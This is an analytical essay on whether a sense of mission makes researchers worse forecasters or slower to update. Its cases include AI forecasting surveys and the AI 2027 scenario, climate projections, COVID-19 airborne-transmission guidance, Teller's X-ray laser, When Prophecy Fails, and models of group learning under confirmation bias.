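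In an ongoing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. The best model had already passed three hours by 8 May, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both groups also raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040. Over nine months, the superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale and the experts by 0.20, which brought the two groups closer together. The superforecasters, who had less invested in the subject, changed their forecasts more, as they should have if their earlier forecasts were further off.

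None of these groups consists mainly of people who fear that AI will destroy civilization. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of 421 survey participants that comes much closer. Most had some experience in AI, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, they forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025.

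Their median forecasts for technical tests were good. They predicted that AI would solve 40% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, and it solved 40.7%. They predicted a score of 88% on a test of software repairs, where AI scored 81%, and 62% on a test of hacking skills, where it scored 82%. They expected the leading companies' annual revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

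In the four questions directly about danger, participants forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk its models posed. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, 30% for helping people make weapons such as biological ones, and 40% for persuading people. OpenAI raised the first three ratings and stopped rating persuasion, so the fourth question had no answer. So a group that was unusually afraid of AI did not exaggerate how quickly these signs of danger would appear. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. However, the survey had no comparison group of people who were relaxed about AI, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

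The participants greatly overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI warns against reading much into this, since many participants probably just picked a round number. But Karger and colleagues found a similar error in the 2022 tournament, where people strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried other participants were. Assuming that others share one's concerns is a common mistake. It need not affect anyone's estimate of the danger itself, but it could mislead a researcher about how an audience will receive a warning.

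The clearest case of worried forecasters predicting faster progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superhuman by the end of 2027, and in one of its two endings they kill everyone. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. A further check, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), put it at 70% to 90%.

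They were therefore too fast, but closer than many people who had dismissed the scenario as fantasy. Todd points out that the scenario described the course of events they considered most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. They also underestimated how much AI companies would earn. They expected the largest to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. People who grade their own forecasts can be lenient, but anyone can repeat these comparisons because the scenario gave numbers and dates.

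### Overconfidence without a mission

Testing whether a belief in high stakes makes experts overconfident requires knowing how overconfident they are without it. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) provide a baseline in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*. They compared more than two dozen measurements of the speed of light, published between 1875 and 1958, with the much more precise value that physicists later established. They did the same for other quantities, such as the charge of the electron. Physicists publish each measurement with a margin of error, so Henrion and Fischhoff could count how often the later value fell outside it.

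The modern value for the speed of light too often fell outside the margins of error that physicists had stated, so those margins were too narrow. In 1941 Raymond Birge, who specialized in combining such measurements, recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4, and remarked that the value had at last settled down. The modern value is 299,792, so his error was four times his stated margin. Measurements from the 1930s had agreed well with one another, but nearly all of them were too low.

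Birge based his margin of error on the scatter he could see, so it missed errors that the experiments shared. Physicists may also have stopped looking for mistakes once their result matched the accepted one, much as the World Bank applicants checked their data less carefully when it showed what they expected. These physicists were overconfident even though none of them thought that civilization depended on the exact speed of light. If researchers on catastrophe also turn out to be overconfident, critics will need to show that these researchers are more overconfident than the physicists were before blaming a sense of mission.

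### Climate scientists

Many climate scientists believe that their field is critical to civilization, and some of their published forecasts are old enough to check. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, examined seventeen projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

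Each projection combines a guess about how much greenhouse gas people will emit with a model of how the climate will respond. Climate scientists are experts only on the response. When Hausfather and colleagues adjusted for wrong guesses about emissions and other outside influences, fourteen of the seventeen projections matched the observations.

The best-known projection came from James Hansen, a NASA scientist who told the US Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun. His conviction was strong enough that he was later arrested several times at protests against fossil fuels. The middle scenario of his 1988 paper projected about 50% more warming than occurred. Most of the error arose because emissions of methane and chlorofluorocarbons (refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer) grew more slowly than he had assumed. His model's estimate of how much the climate would warm in response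 to greenhouse gases was close to what happened. Part of his error was failing to predict the success of a 1987 international agreement to limit chlorofluorocarbons.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, argue that climate scientists tend to understate the danger. They attribute this to scientists' restraint and fear of being called alarmist, which lead them to choose the less alarming of the conclusions they could defend. One of their cases is the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose possible collapse scientists found hard to model. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea because scientists could not yet estimate it. Arctic summer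 sea ice had also shrunk about three times as fast since the 1950s as the average climate model indicated.

Brysse and colleagues discuss selected cases, not a representative set of predictions, so they can show that understatement happens but not that it is more common than overstatement. There are plenty of examples of overstatement too. In another volume of its 2007 report, the IPCC said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim had no sound scientific basis, and the IPCC had to disown it in 2010. Many studies of the damage from climate change have used an emissions scenario called RCP8.5, in which the world burns about five times as much coal as it does now and warms by nearly 5°C by 2100. Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers were presenting this extreme case as "business as usual", when existing policies pointed to about 3°C.

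Climate scientists have projected temperature fairly well, often underestimated the loss of ice, and sometimes exaggerated the damage by assuming implausible emissions. If a sense of mission had pushed their judgement in one direction, these errors should lean the same way. The differences seem to depend more on how well scientists understand the process and on how they publish. A large committee that has to agree on every sentence will tend to drop the frightening possibilities it can't quantify. A single team studying damage gets a clearer result, and probably more attention, from an extreme scenario. Conviction can't be the whole explanation, though it may still affect which scenario a team picks.

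### The first year of COVID-19

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey of 140 British experts (including epidemiologists and statisticians) and 2,086 members of the public. Each person answered four questions about the pandemic's effects by the end of the year, such as how many people in the UK would die. For each question, they gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

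Well-calibrated people would have given ranges that contained three of the four correct answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, and the public's only about 0.5. Members of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test did only slightly better than the rest, so skill with numbers doesn't explain the experts' lead. Both groups underestimated the harm. The experts' median forecast for UK deaths was 30,000 and the public's was 25,000, but the actual number was about 75,000.

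The experts therefore knew more than the public but, like the physicists, were still overconfident. They underestimated a disaster that had already begun. However, many of them were statisticians or other scientists who had not built a career on the threat of pandemics, so the survey provides little evidence about people who had.

Some of the most alarming forecasts from that spring can't be scored because the conditions they assumed never occurred. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London calculated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Britain went into lockdown a week later. Critics who compare the 510,000 with the actual deaths are treating a warning about inaction as a prediction of what would happen. But a scientist can overuse this defence. Unless she has said beforehand what should happen if people do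 act, she can explain any failed forecast of catastrophe by saying that they acted.

### From forecasts to beliefs about one's work

None of these studies asked participants whether they thought their own work could decide the fate of civilization, and a high risk estimate is a poor substitute for an answer. A researcher may put the risk from AI at 1% because he thinks his laboratory has kept it that low. He is closer to the kind of person critics have in mind than a researcher who puts the risk at 30% and considers her own work useless, but his estimate would place him among the sceptics.

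With that limitation, the evidence counts against the broad claim that people who take catastrophe seriously are bad forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, they were about as accurate as others on short-range questions. On AI, they have often been closer to the truth than less worried observers, partly because events happened to go the way they expected. They are also overconfident, as are experts without such concerns.

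Conviction may still distort judgement mainly where nobody can check it. The extreme long-range forecasts that Karger and colleagues found are consistent with this narrower claim. Good short-range scores can't refute it, because someone who reasons carefully about next year's test results might still be careless about 2100. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning predicts this difference, since vague and distant questions leave more room to justify the conclusion one prefers. The same prediction applies to people whose careers or peace of mind depend on the danger being small.

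The next tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Longer-range questions like this will test the narrower claim better than the first 38 did. The institute could also add two questions for its current panel, on how much forecasters think depends on their field and how much on them personally. Later scores would then show whether those who answer "almost everything" are less accurate than colleagues with the same expertise.

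## Resistance to criticism and justified firmness

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament barely changed their minds in four months of debate. As with the experts at Soares's Harvard talk, that alone can't show whether they were entrenched or well informed, because how much people should change their minds depends on how much evidence they already had.

Suppose two psychologists are estimating how strongly a treatment affects people. They measure the effect as *d*, the difference between the averages of the treated and untreated groups, in standard deviations. Both guess that *d* is 0.25, a small effect, and both consider anything below 0.1 trivial. The first has read one study, so his estimate has a standard deviation of 0.145, and he is 85% confident that the effect is more than trivial. The second has seen many good experiments, so her estimate has a standard deviation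 of 0.05, and she is 99.9% confident. A large replication of the original experiment then finds an effect of only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05.

Under Bayes' rule, each of them should average their old estimate with the replication's, weighting each by one over its squared uncertainty. The replication's weight is 1/0.05², or 400. The first psychologist's old estimate has a weight of 48, so his new estimate is about 0.07, and his confidence that the effect is more than trivial should fall from 85% to 27%. The second psychologist's old estimate has the same weight as the replication, so her new estimate is 0.15, and her confidence should fall only to 92%. If his confidence falls only to 60%, he is entrenched, even though it has fallen three times as far as hers.

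This assumes that he trusts the replication. If he thinks its method was poor, he can reasonably change his mind less, provided he would have made the same complaint about a result he liked. She should be less sure than she is if all her experiments share one flaw, as measurements of the speed of light in the 1930s seem to have done, because she has then counted the same evidence many times.

### Psychologists and failed replications

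The first psychologist's numbers come from *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), which used this calculation to test whether scientists change their minds as much as they should. In the study, 1,096 psychologists read summaries of up to three published findings and said how likely each effect was to be more than trivial. At least a year later, they read the results of large replications and answered again.

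When the replication gave them reason to lower their confidence in a finding, it fell from 63% to 28% on average. Bayes' rule, applied to their own starting beliefs, would have lowered it to 5%. When they had reason to raise their confidence, it rose from 68% to 80%, compared with 97% under Bayes' rule. They therefore made about 60% of the change Bayes' rule implied when the evidence was against a finding, and about 40% when it was in favor.

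Some of the shortfall may be reasonable, because the calculation treats each replication as a fair test of exactly the same effect. But psychologists who gave a replication top marks for quality and similarity still stopped at 17% when they should have reached 4%. McDiarmid also had to assume a shape for each person's uncertainty, and he estimates that this uncertainty would have to be nearly three times narrower than he assumed for their modest changes to be correct.

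McDiarmid found few signs of motivated reasoning among the psychologists. Some had predicted how various results would affect them, and they changed their beliefs slightly more than they had predicted. Those who had strongly believed a finding did not clearly become harsher about the replication's methods after it failed. McDiarmid also asked how much each person wanted the finding to hold up. The more invested people lowered their confidence further than others, probably because they started higher. Among people who started with the same confidence, each additional point on a five-point scale of investment was associated with a final confidence about two percentage points higher, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

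In *Can scientists change their minds?*, a comment on the journal version of the study, Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021) conclude that personal investment did not undermine updating. Self-rated expertise in confirmation bias and motivated reasoning also made no difference, while people who scored higher on intellectual humility updated slightly more. Most of the shortfall therefore looks like a general tendency to underweight new evidence, which people can have without caring about the answer.

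The study is a weak test of how people with a mission behave. One of the findings was about whether Americans picture rich people living further north in a city than poor people. Hardly anyone's sense of purpose depends on that finding, and few participants can have been judging their own work. Some may also have guessed the study's aim and tried to look open-minded.

### When a leading scientist dies

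McDiarmid gave the psychologists the unwelcome result, but in ordinary research somebody has to choose to do the critical work, and people may be reluctant to challenge the leading figure in a field. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They followed 3,076 narrow research areas in which 452 eminent researchers had been publishing before they died, while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared these areas with about 31,000 similar ones whose leading researchers were still alive.

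After a star researcher died, former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the area than expected from the comparison, and people who had never worked with the star published about 9% more. Within five years, the increase from non-collaborators had made up for the whole decline. The new papers came mostly from researchers in other fields, not from the star's established rivals. These papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

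Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants and journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a star, and most of those who came later entered areas that had lost an especially accomplished one. However, fewer outsiders entered areas where the star's surviving close collaborators were in a position to limit access to funding or publication.

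None of this shows that the stars were entrenched, because Azoulay and colleagues did not measure anyone's beliefs. They also note that earlier studies gave little support to the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices. A star could have welcomed every objection and still discouraged people from making one. So a researcher who judges her openness by how fairly she answers her critics will overlook those who never wrote to her. Whether the same happens in research on catastrophic risks is unknown. The life sciences consist of many small, clustered fields, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences organized differently.

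### The flood that never came

The most famous evidence that a failed prediction can strengthen a belief comes from a small group near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences, along with several paid observers. No saucers came. Early that morning, Martin announced a new message saying that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists' book, reports that believers who had avoided publicity then began to seek it, and that their faith survived. In 1957 Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel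 discomfort when their beliefs conflict and try to reduce it.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked this story against the psychologists' recently unsealed notes and against UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, had sent a warning to editors. According to the book, nobody published it, but a magazine printed it in September. The notes also record Martin saying that her job until the cataclysm was to gather in recruits. The later burst of publicity therefore looks much less like a change of behaviour.

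The psychologists had also helped cause the events they reported. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to appear, Riecken mocked her first explanation and left the house. Laughead followed him out, and Riecken asked for help with his own supposed doubts. Laughead, who had lost his university job over his beliefs, replied that he had cut all his ties and could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back in and declared that his faith had returned. Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the light.

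The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted." Martin gained new followers under the name Sister Thedra, and they compiled 24 volumes of her teachings. Kelly found no defence of the prophecy or the message about the light in them. He also points to later studies of other religious groups, in which failed predictions generally weakened conviction and recruitment.

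Kelly concedes that for several days the members acted as if they still believed, and that he found no formal retraction by Laughead or his wife Lillian. In her own retraction, Martin reinterpreted the prediction instead of plainly admitting error, much as Ehrlich later said that his famine scenarios had not been forecasts. But there is strong evidence that she and her followers gave up the belief that the book describes as lasting.

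Kelly's critics mostly dispute how much follows from his findings. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas calls the focus on recruitment narrow and says the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. He thinks the study's flaws damage the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly suggests. AlterNet's *How a key psychological concept was undermined once 'UFOs failed to arrive'* quotes Poulomi Saha, a Berkeley scholar writing a book about cults, who accuses Kelly of using evidence selectively. A reader in the forum thread *debunking when prophecy fails* doubted that Kelly had proved the psychologists knew their central claims were false. The same reader added that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues fit their own theory better than Martin did, since they saw a prediction fail and then campaigned for it. Another replied that knowingly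 publishing a falsehood isn't the same as continuing to believe it.

QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a post co-written by the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones, defends dissonance theory. It points out that Festinger never predicted that beliefs always intensify after failure or that the effect lasts forever, and that thousands of later experiments have tested dissonance in other ways. In one, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God afterwards believed in his divinity more strongly. The defence is fair, but the Chicago case still fails as an example of lasting faith.

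Gulyas's objection raises a question that also applies to scientists. Martin abandoned a dated prediction but kept a general belief in alien contact. Kelly counts only the prediction, because that was the psychologists' own standard. A researcher who predicts a catastrophe by a certain year may likewise drop the date but still fear the catastrophe. Ehrlich had some new evidence for doing this. But if the forecast was one of the main reasons for the fear, its failure should weaken the fear too, and a researcher who changes only the date is entrenched.

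### The X-ray laser

Edward Teller, who had asked in 1942 whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, spent much of the 1980s promoting a weapon that he hoped would protect America from nuclear attack. The weapon was a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Teller had helped to found, were trying to build. They planned to surround a bomb in space with thin metal rods that would fire beams of X-rays at distant missiles in the instant before the blast destroyed them. Teller urged President Reagan to support research on missile defence when they met in September 1982. In March 1983 Reagan announced the programme that critics called Star Wars.

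Livermore could test the laser only by exploding bombs under the Nevada desert. After a test in December 1983 appeared to go well, Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the work was entering its engineering phase. This implied that physicists had settled the basic science. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, including the laser, knew that they had not. He drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send it.

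A year later Teller described a far more powerful version to two of Reagan's senior officials. He told one of them, the arms-control adviser Paul Nitze, that a single laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles rose within its field of view. No such device existed. Woodruff drafted another correction, and Batzel stopped that one too. In October 1985 Woodruff resigned as head of the weapons programme. He ended up in a small office that colleagues nicknamed Gorky West, after the city where the Soviet government had exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

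Meanwhile, the evidence that the laser was bright turned out to be faulty. The instruments recorded X-rays reflected from beryllium mirrors. Physicists at Livermore and at Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory, realized that the bomb's radiation could make the mirrors glow, which would add to the laser's measured brightness. A Livermore test with different detectors in December 1985 confirmed that the earlier measurements had exaggerated the brightness. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society judged that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could defend against missiles. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and nobody built the X-ray laser as a weapon.

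The dispute became public in 1987, after Woodruff complained to the University of California, which ran Livermore, that the laboratory had punished him. The university upheld his grievance. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed Teller's statements and Woodruff's objections. Its 1988 report did not conclude that Teller had deliberately deceived anyone.

Teller could defend his position. He had written "potentially", and Batzel maintained that Teller was entitled to give officials his personal opinion. Teller feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in developing the same weapon. He had also been right before when colleagues thought him too hopeful. In 1956 he promised the US Navy a warhead light enough for a submarine's missiles. Many experts doubted that one could be built so soon, but Livermore delivered it by 1960. Calculations showed that his first design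 for a hydrogen bomb would not work, but in 1951 he and Stanislaw Ulam found one that did. With that history, he could reasonably expect physicists to overcome obstacles that looked fatal.

This record of overcoming obstacles justified firmness about the laser's prospects, and the research was worth funding even if it was unlikely to succeed. But the record couldn't justify telling Keyworth that the project had reached a stage it hadn't. Teller's claim was about the current state of the work, and the man in charge of that work disagreed.

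His belief that the laser could save the country probably explains why he went over his colleagues' heads and described results he hoped for as if they were close. It can't explain everything, because Woodruff, who had also spent his career on nuclear weapons and supported research on the laser, wanted the project to succeed and still tried to correct the record.

The laboratory had a financial motive to let the optimistic letters stand, since they brought attention and funds to a project that competed with work at Los Alamos. But hierarchy best explains why the errors persisted. Batzel could stop Woodruff's letters but wouldn't restrain the laboratory's famous founder. Secrecy made this worse by keeping most outside physicists from seeing the test results. If Batzel had let Woodruff send his first letter, Keyworth would have had two conflicting accounts and a reason to ask a third person.

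### Whether COVID-19 was airborne

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." Its advisers believed that the virus spread mostly through contaminated hands and surfaces and through coughed or sneezed droplets, which fell to the ground within about a metre. The WHO therefore told the public to wash their hands and keep at least a metre apart. It recommended respirators, which filter out fine particles, mainly for health workers performing procedures such as inserting a breathing tube.

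This advice is incomplete if the virus also travels in floating particles, because people can then infect others across a closed room, and opening the windows may matter more than disinfecting the tables. Lidia Morawska, a physicist in Brisbane who studies airborne particles, gathered 36 experts who raised this concern with the WHO in early April, without success. In July she and Donald Milton, an American physician and aerosol scientist, published an open letter, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, supported by 239 scientists. Three days later, the WHO accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. By the end of April 2021, its public advice said that the virus could spread this way.

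Much of the disagreement went back to a rule about particle size. Many medical guidelines said, contrary to the physics, that only particles smaller than five microns (thousandths of a millimetre) stay in the air. In still air, a small particle's falling speed grows with the square of its diameter. A particle of five microns takes about half an hour to fall one and a half metres, one of ten microns takes eight minutes, and one of fifty takes twenty seconds. Air currents in a room can keep all of them up for longer. In the 1930s the Harvard engineer William Wells had put the boundary between falling and floating droplets at about 100 microns.

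In 2021 Katherine Randall, Linsey Marr and colleagues traced the origin of the smaller number, five microns, which seems to have come from tuberculosis research. In the 1950s Wells and the physician Richard Riley piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Baltimore to a colony of guinea pigs, and some of the animals caught the disease. Tuberculosis bacteria have to get deep into the lungs to cause infection, and particles much larger than five microns rarely get that far. Health officials later seem to have confused the size of particle that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air, and textbooks repeated the mistake for decades.

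The infection-control experts who advised the WHO had reasons besides the five-micron rule to doubt that the virus was airborne. Early in the pandemic, each infected person passed the virus to two or three others on average, whereas a person with measles, the classic airborne disease, can infect twelve or more. Most people who shared a home with a patient didn't catch the virus. Hospital staff in ordinary surgical masks often seemed to escape infection, and trials with influenza had not clearly shown that respirators protected health workers better. Finding the virus's genetic material in the air did not prove that the air could infect anyone. These experts had also controlled other respiratory diseases for years by guarding against droplets.

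So they had grounds for starting with a low probability of airborne spread and for wanting more than a physicist's calculation before changing their minds, but not for using the word "FACT". In March 2020 the virus had been known for three months, and hardly anyone had tested whether it was airborne. Someone who puts the chance of airborne spread at 20% should tell the public that it is possible, particularly when opening a window is so easy.

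Some of their arguments were also weaker than they looked. Floating particles are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so people would mostly infect those close to them under either theory. Suppose this pattern had a 90% chance of appearing if droplets spread the disease and an 80% chance if floating particles did. Observing it would give a Bayes factor of only about 1.1 in favour of droplets. The low average number of infections was also weak evidence for droplets, because tuberculosis spreads slowly even though it is airborne. A few people were also infecting very many others. At a choir rehearsal in Washington State on 10 March, one singer with symptoms appears to have infected up to 52 of the other 60 people present. Contact and droplets could explain some of these infections, but shared air explains so many far more easily.

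The experts demanded direct proof that floating particles spread the disease, though they had never had such proof that large droplets did. Demanding strong evidence is reasonable, but entrenchment begins when people demand it only of theories they don't already hold.

A belief in high stakes can't explain who was wrong, because both sides believed lives depended on the answer. The aerosol scientists feared people would die in rooms they thought were safe. The infection-control experts feared that calling the virus airborne would cause panic, distract people from washing their hands and use up scarce respirators that staff needed for the most dangerous procedures. The fear about handwashing goes back at least to 1910, when Charles Chapin, an influential American health official, wrote that he found it impossible to teach people to avoid infection by contact while they believed disease came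 mainly through the air.

Respirators were scarce, and both respirators and ventilation are expensive, which may have made the droplet theory more comfortable. But the WHO could have said that the virus was probably airborne and that hospitals should save respirators for those at greatest risk. Hierarchy mattered more. The WHO followed guidance from specialists who came mostly from hospital medicine, and the physicists and engineers who understood how particles move had to argue from outside that group.

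Professional habit best explains the resistance. Infection-control experts had learned the five-micron rule as students, built their hospital precautions on it and seen those precautions work. They also trusted clinical trials much more than physical measurements or reconstructions of outbreaks. None of this required them to feel a sense of mission, think themselves important or want a particular answer.

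In 2022 Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's departing chief scientist, said the organization should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier. In April 2024, after long consultation with experts from several disciplines, the WHO replaced the old vocabulary. It now calls particles of every size "infectious respiratory particles", with no boundary at five microns, and says a disease spreads "through the air" whether people inhale these particles or the particles land directly on their eyes, nose or mouth.

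## How a shared mission affects a research community

The droplet theory could survive at the WHO even if none of the organization's advisers were unusually stubborn, because the physicists who might have corrected them were outsiders. A shared mission can similarly cut a group off from correction, because it affects who joins, who leaves and whose objections the group considers.

### How a mission insulates a field

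Suppose 100 people join a field that studies some catastrophe, and 80 of them think the danger is serious. Each year 5% of the worried people leave, and so do 20% of the unworried, who see less point in staying. After five years, about 62 worried people and 7 unworried ones remain. The share who think the danger is serious has risen from 80% to 90%, although nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who surveyed the field at the start and end might wrongly conclude that the evidence had persuaded people.

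The few remaining sceptics may also find it harder to speak up. If their colleagues think civilization is at stake, a critic who persuades people to relax seems dangerous as well as mistaken.

A sense of urgency weakens outside review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety researchers built their own system for training, funding and publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years in other fields. Many researchers instead post their work on preprint servers or on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people worried about AI. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working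 with me."

Researchers who post on LessWrong instead of submitting to peer review may not be giving up much. Peer review in computer science is often poor, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do the reviewing. Discussion on LessWrong is quicker and can be very detailed. But a journal editor can send a paper to someone who thinks the whole project is misguided, while the people who comment on a forum have mostly chosen to be there. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, LessWrong's moderators check every newcomer's first contribution, and some users' votes count for more than others'. This keeps out careless posts, but it may also discourage a good critic who doesn't share the forum's assumptions.

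Some groups don't publish at all, because they fear their results would help others build dangerous systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), thought that researchers such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had been too secretive. The fear can be reasonable, as it was when Szilard wanted to hide the neutron measurements. But secret research gets little feedback from people who think differently, and secrecy helped the errors about the X-ray laser persist.

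Funding can narrow a field even if every funder is honest. Much of the money for AI safety has come from donors with ties to effective altruism, above all Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. If the main donors all believe that AI could end civilization, projects that start from the opposite belief may never get the money to begin. An article in Transformer also reports that funders, nonprofit researchers and company staff are often friends, former colleagues or couples. The article relies on interviews, so it shows that these ties exist but not that they changed any research result. It discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

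One of the article's examples is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one writer's dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, casts some doubt on the grantmakers' role. Papers on mechanistic interpretability rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, but the dataset records only about $1 million in grants for it. The dataset may miss grants for general support, and it doesn't count company salaries, so Anthropic could still have had a large influence.

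The same dataset suggests that the field now depends less on donors who share its mission. Government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and Britain's AI Security Institute accounts for $159 million of the recorded grants. Governments have their own preferences, but the civil servants who fund research on a danger need not have built their careers on it. The dataset comes with a warning that its counts of events partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched.

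### Why some stubbornness can help

A group can also go wrong because its members respond too readily to evidence. In 1954 an American gastroenterologist named Palmer reported that he had examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. Most researchers reasonably gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and worked on stomach acid instead. But Palmer's stain shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 using a different stain, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers. If a few researchers had stubbornly ignored Palmer, patients might have received antibiotics decades earlier.

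The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case to illustrate a mathematical model of scientific communities. Suppose one treatment works for 50% of patients and another for 49.9%. In each round, every researcher gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment she thinks is better, then shares her results. The success rates are so close that, if one researcher tests each treatment, the worse one will come out ahead nearly half the time.

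When luck makes the worse treatment look too good, researchers keep using it and discover their error. But if bad luck makes the better treatment look poor, they all abandon it, and nobody collects the results that would show they were wrong. Zollman found that this happens more often when every researcher sees everyone's results than when each sees only those of two neighbours, because with fewer connections one unlucky run can't sway the whole group at once. Stubborn researchers also help, because they keep testing a treatment after others have lost faith in it. But when Zollman combined few connections with extreme stubbornness, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

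Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, add confirmation bias to this kind of model. A researcher always accepts her own results, but she accepts a colleague's result with probability λᵗ, where λ is how probable the result was given her existing beliefs and t is the strength of her bias. With t = 0, she accepts everything. With t = 0.5, she has a 32% chance of accepting a result she considered 10% likely.

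Gabriel and O'Connor simulated 1,000 groups at each setting, and the more biased groups agreed on the better treatment more often. Researchers who favoured it kept testing it through runs of bad luck, until the accumulated results persuaded the rest. These researchers were entrenched, because they ignored good evidence, yet their group was more likely to end up right. The biased groups also took longer to agree. All the unbiased groups had agreed within 10,000 rounds, while a few of the most biased still disagreed after 30,000.

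This benefit depends on conditions that a field with a mission may not meet. In the model, even a very unwelcome result has some chance of being accepted. When Gabriel and O'Connor had researchers reject every result below a fixed level of probability, some groups split into permanent camps, and those who preferred the worse treatment never learned that the other was better. The delay also matters more to people who expect a catastrophe within ten years, because they may have to act before the slower but more reliable process has finished.

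Stubbornness can preserve a variety of beliefs only in a group that already has one, and a shared mission may attract people who already agree. The simulated researchers start with random beliefs, so the chance that all six members of a group initially prefer the worse treatment is only about 1 in 64. If a mission attracts people who each have a 90% chance of preferring that treatment, the chance rises to 0.9⁶, or 53%. Nobody in such a group will test the alternative unless the preferred treatment does worse than they expected, and their bias will make them slow to accept that it has.

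The model also assumes that researchers share all their results, and that every trial clearly succeeds or fails. The first assumption fails for groups that keep their work secret, and the second often fails for research on unprecedented catastrophes. Gabriel and O'Connor leave open whether real groups behave this way. Zollman (2025) points out that experimenters can't ask people to stop being influenced by confirmation bias to see what happens to the group. A model can leave the bias out, but this limit on experiments makes its predictions hard to check.

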